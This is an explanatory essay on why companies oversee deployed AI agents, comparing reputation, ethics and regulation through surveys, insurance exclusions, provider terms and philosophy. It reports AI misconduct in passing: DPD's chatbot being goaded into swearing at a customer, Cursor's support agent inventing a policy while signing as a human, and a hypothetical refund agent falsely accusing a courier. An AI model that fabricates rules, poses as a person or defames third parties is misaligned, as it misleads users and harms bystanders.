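# Why companies oversee the AI systems they deploy: reputation, ethics and regulation compared

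## What companies decide when they oversee an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means the ways people check, limit, correct or stop the system while it is in use. For example, an employee may approve each action, an auditor may read a log once a month, or staff may have a switch that turns the system off. Oversight has become more important with the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps and use software tools to run code, send messages, change records and move money. An agent may have acted on an error before anyone notices it, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer.

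Companies have wide freedom to choose how closely they watch the AI systems they use, and their choices vary greatly. Observers usually explain the choice by one of three motives: fear for the company's reputation, ethical commitment, or legal pressure. Comparing these motives first requires knowing what the decisions are and who makes them.

### The parties to a deployment

When an online retailer installs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, the company that built and supplies the agent is the provider. The retailer is the operator, the company or public body that uses an AI system in its own work or products. The customer who types a complaint is the user. Often the user is an employee instead. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents for real use and found that 52% of the systems mainly served a company's own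 staff and 40% served outside customers.

A third party is someone the system affects who does no business with the operator. Suppose a customer tells a retailer's AI agent a parcel never came, and the agent pays the refund and reports the courier to the delivery firm as a suspected thief. The courier never dealt with the retailer and may never learn that software made the accusation.

The AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, calls the retailer a "deployer" and uses "operator" more broadly, to include providers, importers and distributors as well. In the narrower sense, "operator" means only the retailer, the company that decides how the system runs from day to day.

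Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, whom agents ask for permission while working. That arrangement makes some sense for a programmer using a coding agent, who wants the code to be right. It doesn't make sense for refunds, because a customer who wants money back is a poor judge of whether the retailer should pay. The retailer has to check those decisions with its own staff or software.

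### The settings an operator controls

The provider fixes some controls in the product and the operator sets the rest. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Setting | For the refund agent | Cost | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent may read orders and pay up to $50 alone | Little staff time; larger requests wait | Any payment above the limit, whatever its cause |
| Approval before an action | An employee confirms each refund above $50 | Staff time for every case; the customer waits | A wrong payment, before the money leaves |
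| Review of a sample afterwards | A supervisor reads 2% of closed cases | Staff time in proportion to the sample; no delay | A repeated error, such as a misread returns policy |
| Logging | The system records every request and payment | Storage and privacy work; almost no delay | None alone, but staff can trace an error to its source |
| Alerts | Software warns staff when refunds per hour double | Set-up work and false alarms | A sudden change, such as a trick that spreads among fraudsters |
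| Escalation to a person | The agent hands over disputed or unclear cases | Staff on call; delay in those cases | A mistake in a case that the software flags as doubtful |
| Power to stop the system | A named employee can cut off the agent's payment rights | Someone always within reach, and a fallback service | Further harm from an error that someone has noticed |

Permissions are the cheapest of these controls, and many companies rely on them heavily. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that 90% of retailers restrict their agents to looking things up, so a retailer whose agent pays refunds gives it more freedom than most do. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a wider survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics, in which agents could start financial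 transactions at 21% of organisations. A $50 limit on each refund blocks a mistaken refund of $5,000 but allows a thousand mistaken refunds of $40. It also doesn't help a customer whom the agent wrongly turns away, because the agent needs no permission to refuse.

Approval catches errors that a ceiling misses, but it takes a lot of staff time. If the agent handles 2,000 requests a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking all of them takes about 67 hours, a day's work for more than eight full-time employees. Checking only the largest 5% takes a little over three hours. The amount of review needed also depends on the system. *READY*, a study reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), compared two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other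 29.6%. At the retailer, that gap would mean 192 extra checks a day, which a buyer comparing only accuracy scores would be unlikely to foresee.

The mistakes a reviewer can catch depend on what the reviewer sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a person who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a mistake in its details. A supervisor who agrees to "refund the damaged lamp" will not notice that the agent has entered $400 instead of $40. Timing matters as much. If the agent asks only after an irreversible step, the survey classes the exchange as "notification rather than control".

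Reading a sample of cases afterwards causes no delay, but it can easily miss a single error. If a supervisor reads a random 2% of cases and recognises every error in them, a single wrong refund has a 2% chance of being found. For *n* wrong refunds, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 64% for fifty. Sampling therefore suits errors that recur, and a retailer that wants to prevent a rare, serious error needs another control.

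With escalation, people review an AI agent's work only when something looks wrong. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two ways to trigger it. The agent may ask for help when it is uncertain, and a coordinating program then decides whether to pass the question to a person. The coordinating program may also request a review itself if it detects signs such as unusual behaviour or rising costs. Neither method will reliably catch an agent that is confidently wrong about a case that looks ordinary.

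In an IBM survey of 1,667 senior executives, 75% said governance, risk or compliance work had delayed action by AI, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). The figure does not distinguish needless delays from those that give someone time to catch a mistake.

### Nominal and working oversight

Two retailers may choose identical settings and get very different protection, because one retailer's oversight may be only nominal and seldom change what the system does. Working oversight finds errors and leads someone to correct them.

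The clearest measurement of the difference comes from Anthropic, which provides the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run a test with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour the firm was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

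Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the numbers to justify replacing most such requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, and an employee responsible for real money might take more care. These caveats don't explain the decline within sessions as easily. That decline fits what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users were far more critical when the agent showed them a whole plan, rejecting 39% of plans. A retailer might well get more protection from a hundred approvals a day than from two thousand.

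### How people set approvals in practice

An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how closely people oversee an agent when they can choose. Among users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the study allows for other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and the product's default settings pushed newcomers towards approving everything by hand.

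The same study examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 80% came from agents with some visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% showed some human involvement; 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds. However, Anthropic could not see checks that its customers carry out later in their own systems. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where, unlike with refunds, a person can test the result before releasing it.

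Evidence suggests that companies are more cautious than individual programmers. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the 86 deployed systems in their survey ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. Teams they interviewed often released an agent to their own staff first, where mistakes would do less harm. The researchers recruited largely through professional networks and AI events during 2025, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Views can also shift quickly. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports two surveys by the technology outlet VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that allowed some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. A fall that large in one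 month may partly reflect a change in who answered.

### How common oversight is

Public documents suggest that few companies have worked out in detail how to oversee their AI systems. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) presents data from the AI Company Data Initiative on 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Of these, 43.7% say publicly that they have an AI strategy, and 40% report oversight by a board or committee. Only 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 2.7% report a formal register of the AI models they use. Even among the 836 companies that report assessing the impact of their AI, only 28.7% report such a human-oversight policy.

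The researchers built the data mostly by using a language model to search companies' public documents for explicit statements, and they invited the companies to correct the results. A blank may therefore mean only that a company has published nothing on the subject. A retailer, for example, can have excellent refund checks without describing them publicly. The data are even weaker evidence of whether staff apply a policy. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) found that, in an earlier sample of 1,000 companies from the same initiative, 76% of those with an AI strategy reported management oversight, while 41% made the policy accessible to employees or required them to acknowledge it.

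Surveys of executives give much higher figures for AI policies. In September 2026 EY (2026) published a poll of senior AI decision-makers at large US public companies. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports that 98% of the 202 respondents had a formal AI governance policy, yet 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. The 98% figure is so far above 12.4% because the US companies are large, they answered for themselves, and a governance policy need not include a rule on human oversight.

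Usable controls are less common than policies. In the larger EY survey, reported by EconoTimes, 65% of respondents said they could halt an agent or withdraw its access immediately, and 52% had real-time oversight of most or all of their agents. Only 6% had the full set of monitoring, detection and recovery measures that EY recommends. EY sells advice on AI governance, so its definition of a full set deserves some suspicion. The 65% figure doesn't depend on that definition, and it means that about a third of organisations did not say they could stop an agent immediately.

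### Motives, and what would make one effective

A company acts from a reputational motive when it oversees its AI system to avoid a reputational penalty, which is the business it would lose if customers, suppliers, lenders or staff trusted it less. It acts from ethical commitment when its people believe they owe care to those the system affects, whether or not neglect would hurt the company. It acts from a legal motive when it responds to external regulation, which includes both binding rules that public authorities enforce and liability, the duty to pay for harm, which courts enforce. The human-oversight requirement in the EU AI Act is one such binding rule. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, expects that most global companies will have to meet it by December 2027.

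Besides reputation, ethics and regulation, companies oversee AI systems because they want them to work. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners why they had built agents, 80% of those who answered named higher productivity and 12% named reducing risk. Those are reasons for building agents, not for overseeing them, but the same teams accepted less capable agents in return for control, because control made the agents reliable. Much everyday oversight probably comes from this operational interest, which gives companies less reason to catch errors that harm only other people. The retailer loses money when its agent pays a refund it should have refused, but it keeps money when the agent wrongly refuses a refund and loses nothing when the agent slanders a courier. The other three motives matter most for errors like these last two.

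Motives are hard to observe because different ones lead to the same rule. When the retailer requires a person to approve refunds above $50, the finance director may support the rule to prevent losses, the press officer to avoid a bad newspaper story, the lawyer to comply with a statute, and the head of customer service because people deserve a fair hearing. If someone later asks why the rule exists, the company will tend to give the reason that suits whoever is asking.

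A company's motives are easier to identify when reputation, ethics and regulation would lead it to different decisions. Wrongful refusals that customers seldom contest are profitable, rarely reach the press and may break no enforced rule. A retailer that searches its logs for them anyway gives stronger evidence of ethical commitment than one that publishes a list of principles. Timing can also indicate a motive. If a company adds a control just before a law takes effect, the law is a likely cause, unless a scandal or a new product arrived in the same months.

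"Most effective" can mean several things, and a motive may do well on one and badly on another.

- **Amount.** How much oversight does the motive produce? One can count the companies that adopt controls, and the share of a system's actions that those controls cover.
- **Function.** Does the oversight work? *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how often people detect errors, how well they intervene, how long they take and whether they recover from the damage. An operator can plant a false refund claim among real ones and see who notices.
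- **Durability.** Does the oversight last under pressure from deadlines, costs and competitors? In the EY poll that Neely describes, 47% acknowledged that their organisation had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline.

A law might require every company in a country to have people approve its AI system's decisions, yet most of those people might click "approve" without reading. A founder who oversees the system for ethical reasons might have every disputed refund reviewed carefully until she sells the company.

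## The case for reputation and market pressure

Supporters of market pressure argue that a company will oversee its AI systems well if customers, suppliers, staff, lenders, insurers, investors and others it deals with can leave when it doesn't. On this view, managers only have to expect that carelessness will cost them more than care. They need not be unusually good people, and no official has to inspect the company.

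### When keeping a promise pays

The economists Klein and Leffler (1981) set out the standard version of the argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They asked when a seller will deliver the quality it has promised if no court can force it to. In their model, managers want only money and "place no value on honesty per se". Buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but if a seller cheats one of them, all the others hear of it and stop buying.

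Even then, competition alone does not keep sellers honest. Once competition has pushed the price down to the cost of producing good quality, a seller earns nothing extra from future sales, so it loses nothing by driving customers away. It will cheat, and because buyers will expect it to, nobody can sell the better product. A seller keeps its promise only if customers pay a premium over cost and the present value of future premiums is greater than the one-time gain from cheating.

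Klein and Leffler assume that cheating always comes to light, which is unrealistic for oversight. Their condition is easy to extend by adding a chance of discovery, *p*. A company then keeps its promise if

*S* < *p* × *V*

where *S* is the one-off saving from breaking the promise and *V* is the present value of the trade it would lose. If the lost premium is *a* dollars a year for ever and the company discounts future money at a rate *r*, then *V* = *a*/*r*.

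Suppose an online retailer has promised that a person checks every disputed refund. Quietly dropping the checks would save it $3 million. Customers who trust the promise bring in an extra $500,000 a year, which is worth $5 million today at a 10% discount rate. The retailer drops the checks if the chance of discovery is below 60%, because the expected loss is then smaller than the saving. At 50%, for example, the expected loss is $2.5 million, while at 70% it is $3.5 million and the retailer keeps the checks.

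Reputation is a weak deterrent for a company that cares little about the future. A start-up short of cash might discount future income at 20%, which cuts the value of the premium to $2.5 million, so it would drop the checks even if it were certain to be caught. Slow discovery also weakens the deterrent. If customers find out three years late, the trade they take away is worth about $3.8 million today, and a 70% chance of discovery no longer deters the retailer. A company that everyone knows is about to close has no future trade to lose.

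Klein and Leffler also explain why spending on a brand can reassure customers. A company cannot recover what it spent on advertising or an expensive sign if its customers leave, so the spending works like a deposit that it forfeits by cheating them. A famous retailer therefore has more to lose from a scandal over its AI refund agent than an obscure one selling the same shoes.

### Customers and public embarrassment

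Customers can sometimes force a change within a day. In January 2024 a customer of the parcel company DPD in Britain was trying to trace a missing delivery when he got the company's chatbot to swear at him and write a poem about how useless DPD was. He posted the exchange online, where it spread widely. DPD blamed a system update, switched off the AI part of the chatbot and began to rework it.

In April 2025, an AI support agent for the code editor Cursor, which is itself an AI product, told a user that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. There was no such policy, and the agent had signed its emails "Sam". Other users read about the reply online, and some announced that they were cancelling. A co-founder apologised, and the company began to label support emails written by AI. This is close to the mechanism in Klein and Leffler's model, in which customers talk to one another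 and take their money elsewhere. The remedy was modest, though, because a label warns customers to be wary but does not stop the agent from inventing another policy.

DPD and Cursor both responded to an error that a customer could see and quote. A screenshot of a chatbot swearing is easy to share, but a wrongly refused refund looks like any other refusal. Public accounts of both episodes end with the first repairs, so it is hard to know whether either company was reading more of its AI's conversations a year later.

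One company's embarrassment can also affect its competitors. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* describes the scrutiny that followed when a lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell, a global law firm, gave a court a document containing over 40 AI hallucinations, which are errors that a model presents as fact. People in the industry told the publication that law firms in general could soon face tighter insurance terms for AI. That prospect gives every firm a reason to check its filings, but it also means careful firms could face tighter terms because of careless ones. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell sellers apart, poor quality from one seller reduces sales across the industry, and each seller has less reason to take care.

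### Business buyers, staff and investors

Business buyers can make demands of an AI supplier that consumers can't. Before a bank lets a supplier's AI agent talk to its customers, it can demand test results, specify in the contract who must approve which actions, and reserve the right to inspect the logs. Most such contracts are private, so outsiders don't know how common these terms are.

Suppliers pay for certificates to show buyers, which is indirect evidence that buyers ask about oversight. ElevenLabs, a voice agent supplier, advertises itself as the first voice AI company to earn certification with AI insurance under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that has 51 requirements. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, an AIUC-1 assessment covers human review of flagged outputs, formal approval processes and plans for failures. But the supplier holds the certificate,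 and a retailer that buys a certified agent can still give it unlimited payment rights and review none of its cases.

A company with a poor reputation can lose staff as well as customers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) judged in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a good reputation for safety probably helps AI providers attract both talented employees and customers. The paper covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose staff think about AI risk as part of their jobs. A parcel company probably gains much less in recruitment from overseeing its chatbot carefully.

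Investors may sell their shares or demand a better return, but they depend heavily on what a company tells them. Some sue when they think a company has misled them about AI, in what lawyers call "AI washing" suits. These suits concern a company's statements, so it can lower its risk of being sued by saying less about its AI, without changing its oversight.

### Insurers

An insurer pays for some of an operator's mistakes, so it has reason to ask how the operator prevents them. If it charges careful operators less, even a company indifferent to its reputation has reason to be more careful. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* makes this case and compares AI insurance with cyber insurance, where insurers already demand minimum security measures. For instance, an insurer could refuse to cover an AI agent that issues refunds until a named employee had the power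 to stop it.

Many insurers have started by excluding losses from AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies long covered these losses because they didn't mention AI, an arrangement known as "silent AI". Insurers had little past data to use in setting prices. They also worried that AI can repeat one mistake thousands of times, as when a badly calibrated vision system passes an entire run of defective products.

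In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for any "personal and advertising injury" that arises out of generative AI, defined as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses". In US liability policies, such injury includes slander and libel. If the retailer's agent falsely accuses a courier of theft and the courier sues, a retailer with this exclusion would probably have to pay for the case out of its own funds. The exclusion makes no exception for a company whose employees had reviewed the message.

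The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefit plans. The exclusion, reprinted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, applies regardless of how well a company oversees its AI. It removes cover for claims over promises made by a chatbot, the kind of claim that Air Canada lost in 2024, and over "inadequate or deficient policies, practices, procedures, or training relating to Artificial Intelligence".

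Exclusions can still encourage care, because an operator without insurance bears the full cost of its mistakes, but only if the operator knows it has lost its cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that many companies don't know. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but exclusions often arrive as an extra page when a policy is renewed, and some customers probably don't read them. Exclusions also remove the insurer's reason to ask questions, which was the main attraction of insurance as a form of pressure.

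It is unclear how far the exclusions have spread. One of the people who drafted the standard forms told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an attorney who defends clients in complex insurance disputes, expected most types of policy to include some version of them quickly. She also thought competition would hold some insurers back, since a business that uses AI everywhere will find a policy that excludes it less attractive. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach and warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

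Other insurers attach conditions, which affect oversight more directly. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that some cap what they will pay for AI losses, while others require customers to disclose how they use and govern AI before covering them. Whether an existing policy pays can also depend on human review. One interviewee in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* expects lawyers' policies to work normally where people oversee and review the AI's output. He thinks an insurer might refuse to pay if a lawyer had not verified the output, on the ground that the work was no longer a legal service. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan summarise a report in which underwriters may be willing to insure a person's failure to notice a language model's error. Under such terms, a law firm that removes its human reviewer may lose its insurance.

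Advice to companies has begun to reflect this pressure. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) tells risk managers to find out which departments use AI and whether a person must review its outputs before anyone acts on them.

For now, insurers know too little to reward companies for particular controls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that the risk from AI agents is largely unpriced, and argues that insurers need shared incident data, standards and monitoring. Without such data, an underwriter cannot know whether a retailer that reads 10% of its closed cases deserves a lower premium than one that reads 2%. AIUC, the start-up that the AIUC-1 standard is named after, hopes to fill this gap by selling insurance, audits and certification together. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $15 million to do so.

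### Providers' terms

An operator that builds on another company's AI model must accept that company's terms, and the largest providers now require human review for some uses. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a "qualified person must meaningfully review a High-risk AI Recommendation" before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, and the authority to change it. The rule applies in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, insurance, housing, employment and public benefits. If a machine could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time.

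Anthropic exempts some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned from human review. An insurance company may let the AI pay a claim in full without review, but someone must check a refusal or a reduced payment. Left to itself, a company tends to check payments rather than refusals, because only mistaken payments cost it money. The provider's terms therefore require oversight that the operator's own interest would not lead it to provide. This requirement doesn't apply to the retailer, however, because refunds are not among the eleven areas. The retailer must tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but may otherwise decide who reviews what.

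OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include critical infrastructure and migration. OpenAI does not specify in this rule who must review an action or how closely, so an employee who approves every case after a glance would arguably satisfy it.

Anthropic may warn a customer who breaks its rules, or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. That is a serious threat to a business built on one model, but the provider first has to notice the breach. Anthropic can see what its model produces, but usually not whether a customer's loan officer read the recommendation properly or clicked "approve" after two seconds. A provider also loses revenue each time it cuts off a customer, so it has some reason not to search hard for breaches.

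### Speed and flexibility

Private rules can change much faster than statutes. OpenAI announced its latest terms on 21 October 2026, and they took effect thirty days later. An earlier notice from Anthropic required human review only for consumer-facing uses and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, applies to anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation, including an employer ranking job applicants. By contrast, most companies have until December 2027 to meet the EU's human-oversight requirement. A provider's terms also bind its customers in many countries at once.

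A provider can loosen its rules just as quickly. OpenAI once reviewed the applications that developers built on its models, and it changed this policy without any legislative debate. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying on monitoring instead.

Market pressure can also adapt to each company's use of AI. A shop whose AI refunds $20 T-shirts and a hospital whose AI adjusts drug doses need very different oversight, and an insurer or a large customer can ask each for as much as its risks justify. A rule that covers both tends to be too strict for the shop or too lax for the hospital.

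Klein and Leffler think reputation is most useful for qualities that are hard to define in a contract or measure in court, such as the taste of a hamburger. Attentive oversight is also such a quality. A statute can require a person to approve each refund, but it is much harder to write a rule that makes the person think about it. Customers can leave without defining attentive oversight or proving that a company lacks it. But they can't judge a company's oversight as easily as they can taste a hamburger, which weakens the argument for relying on reputation.

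### What outsiders cannot see

Customers usually can't tell how well a company oversees its AI systems. A customer who asks an AI agent for a refund sees its answer, and perhaps a sentence on the website about human review, but not how many cases the reviewer handled that day. If the agent wrongly refuses her refund, she may assume that the returns policy is strict. Economists call something a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality even after buying it, and much of oversight fits that description.

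As a rough calculation, suppose the retailer has dropped its checks and each wrongful refusal has a one in a thousand chance of becoming a public story that reveals this. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* refusals becomes such a story is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 39% for 500 refusals, and it reaches 60%, the level at which the retailer would have kept its checks, at about 900. Reputation could therefore deter a retailer that expects thousands of wrongful refusals from dropping its checks, but fail to deter one that expects a few hundred. It would also do least to prevent rare errors, even grave ones.

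Supporters of market pressure reply that outsiders don't have to watch the company themselves if someone they trust does it for them. In the example, an audit that raised the chance of discovery from 50% to 70% would make the retailer keep its promise. Careful companies have a reason to agree to audits, because they gain if they can prove that they are careful. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces voluntary audits to companies' need to manage reputational and technical risks.

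The best-known certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. An outside auditor checks whether an organisation has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews for its AI. Both providers and operators can obtain the certificate, which makes it more relevant to the retailer than AIUC-1. In Mökander's terms, the ISO audit is process-oriented, meaning that it examines how an organisation governs its AI. He argues that auditors should combine such audits with technology-oriented ones, which test how a system behaves. An ISO certificate is reasonable evidence that the retailer has decided and documented who reviews refunds, but an auditor would have to submit planted claims to learn whether the reviewers catch errors.

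Buyers also learn little from a certificate unless careful companies can obtain it more easily than careless ones. If the auditor mostly reads documents, a careless company can pass by writing good documents. Mökander finds this problem in the older field of workplace and food safety, where audits sometimes became box-ticking and created a false sense of security. Safety auditors also need the company's cooperation to see the evidence, and he expects AI auditors to have the same difficulty because of trade secrets and privacy law.

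A certifier usually earns its fee from the company it certifies. Credit-rating agencies were paid this way when they gave high ratings to bad securities before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders argue that AIUC avoids this conflict of interest because it would lose money if an agent it had certified and insured caused harm. That is a real incentive, but it covers only harms for which someone can make a successful claim, so AIUC loses nothing when a customer never contests a refusal.

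Public databases of AI incidents also help, because real customers forget, whereas Klein and Leffler assume that buyers always remember a seller that cheated. With a searchable record, a purchasing manager can find a supplier's failure years after newspapers stopped covering it. But the AI Incident Database, the best known of these collections, relies largely on press reports, so it is more useful for keeping a record of known scandals than for uncovering new ones.

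Insurers' claims files could reveal more, because they include harm that newspapers never reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* names as a model the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists study finished malpractice claims to find out why patients were harmed. Underwriters could use an equivalent for AI agents to learn which controls had failed before a loss. Insurers would have to cover those losses and share what they learn with competitors.

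## The case for ethical commitment

Audits, incident databases and insurers' files reveal a company's failures only if somebody notices the harm and reports it, and some errors by AI systems go unnoticed or unreported. Supporters of ethical commitment argue that only a company that cares about the people its system affects will look for mistakes that outsiders don't notice and no rule covers.

### Kant's shopkeeper

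Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*, gives the classic example of good conduct with a doubtful motive. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price and doesn't overcharge even an inexperienced customer. Any prudent merchant does the same where there is a lot of trade, because "his own advantage required it". Fair prices therefore don't prove that the shopkeeper acts on a principle of honesty.

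Velleman, a contemporary philosopher, describes two shopkeepers. One gives correct change to attract customers. The other would like to short-change people and refrains only because it is forbidden. On an ordinary day they behave the same way. But suppose a tourist who doesn't know the coins and has a train to catch comes in when nobody else is in the shop. The first shopkeeper no longer has a reason to be honest, while the second has the same reason as before.

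Kant was asking which actions have moral worth. Barbara Herman (1981), in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty*, connects this to the question of which shopkeeper a tourist should trust. A merchant who follows his own interest does the right thing only when circumstances happen to make it profitable.

An online retailer is in the position of the shopkeeper at closing time when its refund agent makes errors that nobody will ever trace. Reputation protects its human checks only if *S* < *p* × *V*, that is, if the saving from dropping them is smaller than the chance of discovery times the trade at stake. With *p* at zero, any saving is reason enough to drop them. For a company with an ethical motive, the condition becomes

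*S* < *p* × *V* + *M*

where *M* is the amount its managers would give up to avoid wronging people. With a saving of $3 million and $5 million of trade at stake, a 50% chance of discovery leaves a gap of $0.5 million for *M* to fill. If discovery is impossible, *M* has to exceed the whole $3 million. The formula assumes that the motives simply add up, although a fine can sometimes weaken a moral motive.

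A Kantian would object to *M* because it puts a price on a duty. Someone who regards breaking the promise as ruled out doesn't compare the two sides. But a company with a price will break the promise once the saving is large enough.

Kant also distrusted sympathy. He imagined a philanthropist so absorbed in his own sorrow that other people's troubles no longer move him, but who still helps them out of duty. Employees who oversee an AI system may feel for a customer whose angry letter they have read, but a courier whom the system wrongly reports as a thief never writes to them. If they rely on sympathy alone, they will tend to overlook the people they never hear from.

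### Oversight without an audience

The argument for relying on ethical commitment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders cannot see some of the harm that an AI system does.
2. Rules lag behind the systems, so no rule names some of the checks that would prevent harm.
3. The operator knows its own system best, and is sometimes the only one able to find the harm.
4. Some oversight will therefore happen only if the operator has a motive that needs no audience.

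Harm is especially hard to see when it shows up only across many decisions. Suppose the refund agent refuses 6% of requests in fluent English and 12% of similar requests from people who write English badly. Each refused customer sees only their own case, and only someone with the logs can compare thousands. Outsiders could still find out if a researcher sent matched requests in good and bad English, or if an employee told a journalist. But the researcher would have to suspect the pattern first, and the employee could report it only if someone in the company had examined the logs.

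The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six years before most companies must meet its human-oversight requirement. Since then AI has gone from chatbots that few people used to agents that pay out money, which supports the second premise. Critics can answer that general legal duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, apply to new technology from the first day. The premise is more convincing for specific checks. For example, someone at the retailer has to think of comparing refusal rates by quality of English, because a duty of care doesn't specify that check.

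The third premise needs qualifying. EY's poll found that some large companies cannot detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. The provider may also understand the underlying model far better than the operator does. But the operator has the returns policy, the order records and the complaints, so it is in the best position to find a wrongful refusal, even if it doesn't look for one.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to errors that harm other people. The retailer already has an operational reason to look for errors that harm its own business, even when no one outside is watching.

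The argument also shows only that ethical commitment is needed, not that companies have it. Caring about people doesn't make anyone good at protecting them. A kind manager may have an employee review every decision and believe this keeps customers safe, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through.

### Whether a company can have a motive

People can care about one another, but it is less obvious that a company can. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), Peter French argued that companies act on intentions of their own. He pointed to a corporation's "internal decision structure", which consists of a chart of who decides at each level and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. Suppose the retailer's board decides that its agent may not accuse a named person until an employee has checked the evidence. Ten years later, staff may still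 follow the policy even though every director who voted for it has left. French would say that the reason for the check now belongs to the company.

John Danley, an early critic of French, replied that only beings with minds can intend anything, so responsibility always falls on individuals. He also doubted that organisation charts describe how companies really decide. The directors may have approved the policy without reading it, and a team leader may have told staff to ignore it.

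In *Group agency*, List and Pettit defend a view closer to French's, that some groups are agents over and above their members. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors agree that the retailer should pay for a review of refusals if and only if wrongful refusals do serious harm and reviewers would catch them.

| | Serious harm? | Would reviewers catch it? | Pay for review? |
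|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. To act sensibly, the board needs a procedure for resolving the contradiction. It might vote on the two reasons and accept whatever follows. It would then pay for the review even though two of the three directors would vote against it, so its decision can't be inferred from what most directors think about the review. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general, given a few modest conditions on how a group forms its judgements.

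This shows that a company can hold a view that most of its directors reject, though holding a view is not the same as caring. Oversight requires the company to reliably treat harm to the courier as a reason to act, but doesn't require it to have feelings. List and Pettit hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the choice and has control over the outcome. The retailer can meet all three conditions, since it has the logs, staff who can interpret them and the power to change the agent's settings. *The normative standing of group agents* (2012) finds support in the philosophy of mind for the idea that groups are fit to bear legal responsibilities, but disputes some of List and Pettit's claims about the value of granting those responsibilities.

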